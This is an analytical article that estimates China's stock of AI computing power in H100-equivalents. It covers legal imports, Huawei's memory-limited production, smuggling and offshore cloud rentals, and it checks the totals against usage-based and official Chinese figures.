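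The figure for AMD's MI308X looks too high. It implies that each chip is worth 0.66 of an H100, which would give the chip a US performance score of about 10,500. AMD designed the MI308X to score below 4,800, the threshold at which export limits applied, so each one can be worth at most 0.30 of an H100. Correcting this would lower the total by about 12,000 H100e, leaving it well within the interval.

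Counting orders as deliveries is a more damaging mistake. An extra 1.3 million H20s were on order when Washington stopped sales, but Nvidia's revenue for that quarter accounts for only about 400,000 of them. Including the other 900,000 would have inflated the legal total by about 135,000 H100e, or more than a quarter. ChinaTalk avoids this problem by leaving out orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which were still awaiting approval at the time of its count.

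### How many chips Huawei can finish

Huawei is not a listed company and discloses much less about its sales, so estimates of its output rely on information from its supply chain. A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Another factory mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. Huawei's older Ascend 910B has one large die and 64 gigabytes of memory, while the 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each.

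Some packages fail, and the share that work is the packaging yield. The number of finished 910Cs is therefore:

finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Whichever input runs out first limits how many chips can be made, so spare dies add nothing to output if there is no memory to go with them.

Huawei had plenty of dies. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 in breach of American controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. Each 910C uses two dies, so three million dies are enough for 1.2 million 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80%.

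The Chinese foundry SMIC also makes Ascend dies, but large dies are hard to produce without defects. In an illustration from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure around 665 square millimetres, and 35% for 400-square-millimetre dies. These are not measured yields, but they help explain why Huawei reduced the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres, even though each finished chip is slower than a 910C.

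Counting dies as chips would greatly overstate Huawei's output. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a memory shortage. Even with unlimited memory and no packaging failures, 1.5 million dies would make only 750,000 910Cs, since each 910C uses two dies.

### From memory stacks to finished chips

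Chinese companies rushed to buy foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect around the start of 2025. Epoch AI puts the stockpile at about 13 million stacks, mostly an older type from Samsung, and assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million.

A working 910C contains eight stacks. If a fifth of packages fail, and their memory is lost with them, each working chip uses up ten. A 910B uses up five. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from the stockpile in late 2024 and 2025:

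300,000 × 5 + 610,000 × 10 = 7.6 million stacks used

10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks left

2.8 million ÷ 10 = 280,000 more 910Cs

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left part of the stockpile unused. This brings its total for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs. It calls its estimate of smuggled memory "highly speculative".

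The result depends heavily on the size of the original stockpile. The table compares Epoch AI's figure with two smaller ones, leaving Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged.

| Stacks in the stockpile | Huawei's 80% | 910Cs if all the memory went into them | H100e | Balance after production to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 10.4 million | 1,040,000 | 800,000 | 2.8 million left |
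| 7 million | 5.6 million | 560,000 | 430,000 | 2.0 million short |
| 2 million | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 120,000 | 6.0 million short |

A stockpile of 2 million stacks is hard to reconcile with the number of chips Huawei appears to have sold. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, which would have used 7 million stacks. A stockpile of 7 million is possible only if about 2 million more stacks came from somewhere else, in which case none were left for 2026.

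Huawei's share of the stockpile matters almost as much as the stockpile's size. If Huawei got 60% of the 13 million stacks instead of 80%, it had enough left at the end of 2025 for only 20,000 more 910Cs. Estimates of what remains are this sensitive because they are the difference between two large, uncertain numbers.

### Disagreement about 2025

Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 AI chips from all of China. Epoch AI suspects this figure covered only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude anything with a TSMC die or Korean memory. McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, half of them 910Bs. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI gave this projection the most weight for the 910C because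 it was the most detailed.

SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips would contain 1.46 million dies, close to the 1.5 million in the estimate that McGuire quotes. The firm's two figures for finished chips therefore seem to be based on similar die counts but different assumptions about how much memory Huawei could obtain.

Later sales data support the high estimates. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. McGuire had deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000, double the highest public estimate he knew of. His conclusion still holds, since he calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of the computing power that Nvidia produced that year.

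### The other Chinese makers

ChinaTalk's domestic total covers ten companies. The Huawei figures are the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025.

| Maker | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 498,971 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 201,798 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
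| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,388 |

Huawei made about half of these chips but accounts for more than three-quarters of their computing power. T-Head ranks second in both number of chips and computing power, though its 470,000 chips provide less computing power than 92,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

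The 90% interval runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting chips, especially Huawei's, to H100e rather than from counting them. Published speeds for Huawei's 910B, for example, range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Also, ChinaTalk's figures for the five smallest makers stop around mid-2025.

Company accounts can give a better count where they exist. Shanghai-listed Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted the small chips that Cambricon makes for devices outside data centres. These brought in 3.39 million yuan in 2025, which implies about 7,200 units at the previous year's price of about 471 yuan each. That leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip, which is about 5% below IDC's figure of 116,000.

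Cambricon made about 10,000 more chips in 2025 than it sold, so production figures can overstate what customers received. For 2024, Epoch AI's method gives about 25,000 Siyuan 590s. The two years total 135,000 chips, compared with 170,000 in ChinaTalk's table. At 0.26 H100e per chip, the difference is only about 9,000 H100e.

### Huawei's production in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei itself expects to make the same number. Epoch AI's estimate is based on three kinds of chip and four supplies of memory. The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion rates, about 0.5 for a 950 and 0.8 for a 910C.

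| Chip | Memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Half of the chips contain no HBM. Huawei apparently designed the 950PR around ordinary memory because it could not get enough HBM, and the chip moves data to and from memory at half the 910C's speed. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China.

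That last group matters most for later years, because Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve would greatly exaggerate the year's output, since CXMT reaches that rate only in December and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI says that allowing for these two delays cut its estimate for 2026 by three quarters.

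Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM, which would be about 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, but its chips would get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times.

### What the 2026 sales figures count

On 13 October Reuters reported IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) puts Nvidia at 678,000 chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei at 572,000, up from just over 300,000. T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The many articles with these numbers all rely on a single IDC report that Reuters saw, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

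By IDC's count, Nvidia was still the largest single supplier in the first half of the year, but Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, together outsell it. Some headlines had already gone further, including ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), which reported that local chipmakers such as Huawei were taking the lead.

Estimates of market share also vary by research firm. IDC gave Nvidia 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, while TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, gave all foreign suppliers together 34% for the same year, so the two firms must be counting different things. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects the foreign share to fall to 21% in 2026.

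According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million chips to China in 2025 alone, more than the 1.9 million that ChinaTalk counts for all of Nvidia's legal sales there since 2020. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that Epoch AI, ChinaTalk's source, leaves out Nvidia's weaker data-centre cards.

*英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, notes that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether they include the B200 and B300, advanced chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Without the product mix, nobody can convert these units into computing power. If all 678,000 were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100e, but if they were all B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they would equal 1.7 million.

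### Leading in units, small in compute

Huawei's 572,000 chips are easier to convert. Epoch AI's forecast for the year implies an average of 0.59 H100e per chip, or about 340,000 H100e in total. If most of Nvidia's Chinese sales were H20s or similar chips, Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in China in total computing power, though not in number of chips.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worldwide in 2026, with computing power equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is less than 4% of that, and no more than 6% even at the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap to two disadvantages that multiply together. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power.

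So Huawei can be the biggest seller of AI chips in China and still be a small producer of computing power. American controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market, so a table of Chinese sales compares Huawei only with the chips that can still be sold there.

### The count at the end of 2026

The H200 is the main uncertainty in the import count. When Washington announced that it would allow sales, McGuire modelled exports of 3 million H200s in 2026, which would have been more than twice China's legal and domestic stock. Known shipments have been small, and no total appears to be public. Beijing's reported ceiling is 200,000 H200s. If each counts as one H100e, legal imports would be between ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 H100e and about 660,000, plus any other chips in IDC's Nvidia figure.

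Domestic chips have added more. IDC's first-half shipment figures for Huawei and the next four Chinese makers come to roughly 400,000 H100e at the conversion rates above, which would lift ChinaTalk's domestic total to about 1.3 million by the middle of 2026. If Huawei makes all the chips that Epoch AI expects, the total reaches at least 1.8 million by the end of the year. Huawei would have to ship more in the second half to get there, since it shipped only 38% of the forecast 1.5 million chips in the first six months and did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter.

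## Estimating smuggled chips and rented foreign computing

The rest of China's computing power comes from unreported chips. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips amount to 452,000 H100e and that Chinese companies use about 1,026,000 H100e in foreign data centres. Smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies keep their customer lists private, so analysts have to extrapolate from the cases that have become public.

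The most detailed public model of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from chips that went missing outside China ("diversion") and once from sales inside it ("resale"), and combines the two.

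### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases that prosecutors or journalists have described. Together they involve about 280,000 H100e, and two of the cases account for nine-tenths of that.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The US Justice Department accuses several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors state outright only that $510 million worth arrived, which would be about 29,000 H100e, but they also say that "most" of the servers went there. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

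The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia located about 86,000 of them. The remaining 50,000 are not necessarily in China, so Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of them being there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Taking the middle of each range, and the ten smaller cases at face value, gives:

106,000 + 55,000 + 28,000 = 189,000 H100e

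Epoch AI then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, with a central value of 80%. That leaves about 151,000 H100e.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become public. Nobody has measured this for chips. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%. Epoch based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than most illicit trade because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier deals.

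The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Detection rate | Total after the discounts | Total if every allegation is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,510,000 H100e | 2,800,000 H100e |
| 25% | 604,000 H100e | 1,120,000 H100e |
| 80% | 189,000 H100e | 350,000 H100e |

The same 12 cases can therefore support a total of 189,000 or one eight times larger. A detection rate of 25% also means that undetected smuggling is three times as large as detected smuggling. That is easy to believe for sellers who handle a few dozen chips at a time, but harder to believe for schemes as large as the one at Supermicro, which are more likely to attract attention. Applying a single rate to all cases ignores this difference.

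The table uses one value for each unknown. Epoch AI instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown from the range the analyst considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the central estimate, and the 90% interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5% of results. A simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but it can't correct a range that the analyst chose badly. For diversion, Epoch AI's simulation gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The ends of that interval are close to the ends of the table's middle column.

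### Counting sellers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 vendors and *The New York Times* reported nearly 100. Some vendors sold dozens of chips a month, and one described an order for 2,000.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It took these ranges from an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In proportional terms, the middle of the ranges is about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each:

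75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some buyers bypass these vendors and arrange their own imports. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the open grey market, which raises the figure to roughly 143,000 chips for the year.

Multiplying the two low values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high values gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI's simulation gives the whole market a shared good or bad year, then varies each vendor's sales around it. This is a compromise between varying each vendor independently, which would make the total look too certain because good and bad years would cancel out, and assuming every vendor sold the same amount, which would make the range too wide.

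The number of vendors is less certain for 2025, and Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had blocked H20 sales to China. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion in smuggled chips reached China in those months, about $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era.

Over both years, the resale side gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

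### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI gives more weight to its diversion estimate, the lower of the two, because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000, although a weighted average of the two central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, would be at most 615,000. It is higher because the simulation averages individual draws, and both sets of draws include a few very large values.

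For example, suppose each side is equally likely to give 1, 2 or 6, with a median of 2. Averaging every possible pair gives 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 3.5, 4, 4 and 6. The median rises to 3.5 because any pair that includes a 6 averages at least 3.5.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a draw that is too high on one side is often offset by a lower one on the other. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the errors on the two sides are independent. But five of the cases count towards both sides, and the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale may include some of Supermicro's, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

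### Why the published estimates differ

The CNAS estimate covers 2024. ChinaTalk adopted it for that year and ran its own simulation for 2025.

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total H100e, as published | 452,000 | 663,000 |

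Epoch AI estimates about a quarter more smuggled chips than the other two estimates but nearly 50% more computing power, because it assumes the chips were better. For 2024, it assumes 83% were Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate. The rest are mostly A100s, which each have less than a third of the computing power of a Hopper chip.

The 2025 estimates differ in how many of the smuggled chips they count as Nvidia Blackwells, such as the B200, which is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were Blackwells, for an average of 1.7 H100e per chip. ChinaTalk's figures average 1.4, which implies a Blackwell share of about 30%. The higher share has better support, because the *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most widely available chip on the grey market and most of Megaspeed's missing chips appear to be Blackwells.

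The two yearly figures in the middle column add up to 415,000 H100e, not 452,000. ChinaTalk counted all the chips in the 2024 estimate as H100s, while the lower figure allows for the A100s among them.

A single news story can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro case became public, which raised it by 30%. Some increase was reasonable, but analysts who already allow for undetected smuggling should treat a new discovery partly as evidence that the detection rate is higher than they assumed. If they add each new case and divide by 25%, every chip that investigators find adds four to the total.

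### Evidence since the model appeared

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of price to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e.

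Some of those servers may not contain AI chips, and some may belong to Megaspeed, which operates in Malaysia. But if most of the gap consists of AI chips, an 80% detection rate is hard to defend, because it implies a total of about 189,000 H100e, which would leave almost nothing for other routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace several such routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

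In one of the two largest cases, Supermicro's servers reportedly went to OBON, a company in Bangkok, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. That makes it unlikely that most of them stayed in Thailand, and supports the upper part of the range that Epoch AI used.

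The evidence on whether Megaspeed smuggled chips is mixed. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of the company's chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald also cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, and notes that nobody knows how many of those Megaspeed itself bought. If Megaspeed smuggled nothing, the calculation above falls from 604,000 to about 430,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate. If the 240,000 figure is right, one network moved more than half of the 449,000 chips in Epoch AI's two yearly estimates.

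*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that American prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers it exported to Malaysia, and Malaysia is checking whether chips were re-exported. Estimates for this case currently range from zero to 111,000 H100e, and any of these inquiries could produce a firm number.

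### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Offshore compute is the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk estimates it at 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, using another Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation uses tender documents and news reports to set plausible sizes for clusters in Southeast Asia, the United States, Europe and elsewhere that serve Chinese companies. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. A few projects have confirmed chip counts, which narrows their ranges.

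ChinaTalk then multiplies the result to account for undiscovered rentals. This multiplier serves the same purpose as the detection rate in the smuggling model and is based on similarly little evidence. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would answer.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower limits for that amount. The upper limit starts with the 20 million H100e that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the roughly 5 million that American AI labs use, and examining the unidentified buyers more closely, lowers the upper limit to roughly 9 million. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, counts what China is known to rent.

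The upper limit of 9 million is everything available to rent, so Chinese companies could reach it only if no one else rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit of 670,000, if the reports are accurate. That is about 7% of the rentable supply, while ChinaTalk's estimate is about 11%. Both are plausible, and part of the gap may come from ChinaTalk's allowance for undiscovered rentals.

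### Why the rentals were legal

American export law governs the movement of goods, and BIS did not treat cloud services as exports, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains. So a company in Malaysia could buy a B200 and rent it to a customer in Beijing, even though Nvidia could not ship one there.

The export rules treated owning chips differently from renting them. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever it is located. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy the chips that ByteDance could rent from Oracle. Renting is sometimes hard to distinguish from owning. Alibaba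 reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which Grunewald thinks makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips it was renting.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026. The act would let BIS license remote access directly, but the Senate has not passed it. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

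The licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in November 2026 works without the act because it applies to hardware sent to data centres that serve Chinese companies above a set limit. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after their chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several of them.

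Some renting can continue under the rule. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. The exemption could matter a good deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and someone will have to check that chips rented to recommend videos are not used for anything else. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

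The estimates of about 0.7 million to 1 million H100e are still the best available, but they describe rentals from before the rule. The rule may also improve the evidence. Tang reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, information that ChinaTalk could not get. It is unclear whether BIS will publish any of it.

### Whether rented chips can train large models

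ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use offshore chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A reader commented that latency between China and a foreign data centre should not matter for training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

Network delay doesn't prevent a lab from training a model on a rented cluster abroad. Chips working on the same run need fast connections to each other because they constantly exchange results, but delay between the cluster and the engineers supervising it matters very little. The main thing that has to cross the border is the training text, which can be sent in advance. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 59 terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection could carry that in 13 hours, compared with 54 days for the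 training run.

ChinaTalk's doubt does apply to a training run that combined chips in Johor with chips in China, or small rentals from many providers. The roughly one million offshore H100e are spread across separate sites, so the largest run they could support depends on the largest single site a Chinese company can rent. BIS evidently thinks some sites are big enough to train advanced models, since its stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to do so.

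### When to count offshore chips as China's

Estimates of what Chinese labs can train should include offshore chips. A lab that rents 20,000 B200s in Malaysia can train the same model as one that owns as many in Shanghai, as long as it can send its data to Malaysia.

The United States could cut off China's access to offshore chips, so an estimate of the computing power China would keep excludes them. On ChinaTalk's figures, ending all foreign rentals would reduce China's computing power from 2.8 million H100e to about 1.8 million. Smuggled chips stay in the count because Washington cannot recall chips already in China, although Nvidia can refuse to repair them.

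Adding smuggled and offshore chips together can also count some chips twice. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips could be in Malaysian warehouses, where they may be available to rent, or they could have been smuggled into China. An analyst who counts all 136,000 of Megaspeed's imported chips as offshore compute and also counts the missing 50,000 as smuggled would overstate the total by as much as 111,000 H100e.

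## Checking the total against other evidence

ChinaTalk's total is the sum of its estimates for four channels.

| Channel | Low end (H100e) | Central estimate (H100e) | High end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Subtotal inside China | 1,149,000 | 1,819,000 | 3,015,000 |
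| Offshore chips | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | 1,749,000 | 2,845,000 | 4,815,000 |

Without offshore chips, the central estimate is about 1.8 million H100e, which happens to equal the low end of ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the full total.

That interval, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, nearly matches the sums of the low and high ends in the table. Adding the ends makes sense only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, and a rough calculation gives about 2.2 million to 4 million. But the ranges for smuggled and offshore chips depend on guesses about how much has gone undetected, so the wider interval is safer.

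### Working backwards from use

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated the total by adding up the computing power needed to train and run China's models, then working out how many chips that would take. Corvino and Aqib Zakaria, who made the channel-by-channel count, did not compare results until both had finished.

Corvino estimates that running finished models keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item, about 50,000, is for businesses that build AI into their own software. He started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each process more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 process more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers need at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added a guess for other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. He also allots 30,000 H100e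 to recommendation systems and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, though he trusts the last figure least.

Some items are hard to reproduce. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the rate he uses for businesses, they would need about 16,000, so his figure holds only if casual queries use far less compute per token.

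For training, he starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raises that figure by half because he assumes Chinese labs understate their computing. He then scales it up to cover several large runs a year at five major companies, plus smaller labs, state bodies and other kinds of model, which gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumes that training clusters run at 80% of capacity for four months of the year, or 2,336 hours per chip.

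Busy chips are only part of the stock, so Corvino makes two adjustments for idle ones:

237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000 H100e for running models

298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 55% allows for quiet hours and spare capacity in clusters that serve customers. The 20% is his estimate of the share of all purchased chips in use at any given moment. The rest are in transit, awaiting installation, held in reserve or idle between training runs.

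The last step counts some idleness twice. If 20% is the share of chips at work, it should apply only to chips at work, but the 559,000 H100e it is applied to already include idle ones. Spread over a whole year, 298 million H100e-hours keep about 34,000 H100e busy, so the consistent calculation is:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

That is half of Corvino's result. His figure could still be right if the 20% means the share of chips assigned to a working cluster, but then four-fifths of China's chips would be in transit, being installed or in reserve, which is hard to believe.

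Even without this problem, the agreement between the two totals would be weak confirmation. Nobody has measured the percentage used in the last step. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Using 15% would give 3.7 million, and 25% would give 2.2 million. Two sound methods with errors this large would usually produce totals much further apart, so the close match is mostly luck. The overlap between their ranges is modest evidence that the total is in the low millions.

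Corvino's projections also show how much the method depends on assuming that a fixed share of chips is busy. If the amount of computing needed to run models grew fivefold in 2026, the same formula would give 11 million H100e by the end of the year, but Huawei is expected to add less than 1 million. China would have to meet that demand mainly by using existing chips more heavily and using less compute per token, so the assumed 20% share would be out of date.

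### The official Chinese figure

A reader of Zakaria's article pointed out that the Chinese government publishes its own number. In January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, told a press conference that China's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,590 exaFLOP/s in 2025 (China Daily, 2026). One exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second, and "intelligent computing" is the usual Chinese term for computing on AI chips.

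Converting Zhang's figure into a chip count requires knowing its numerical precision, which the National Data Administration, a government agency, gave in its June report on China's digital development. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, puts the total at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, the same as Zhang's figure. Xinhua's summary of the government report says the figure is for 16-bit numbers.

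An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. The conversion is therefore:

1.59 × 10^21 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed instead would give 800,000, an error of a factor of two.

The official figure describes facilities in China, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, not the full 2.8 million. The official figure is about 12% lower. Installation time may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI, whose sales data ChinaTalk uses, counts a chip when its maker records the revenue, which can be when the chip reaches a server assembler. Installing it in a data centre may take weeks or months more.

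Officials have since published later totals, for March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and for June (Xinhua, 2026). An earlier figure, 788 exaFLOP/s for the middle of 2025, comes from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

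| End of | Official figure (exaFLOP/s) | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1,600,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1,900,000 |
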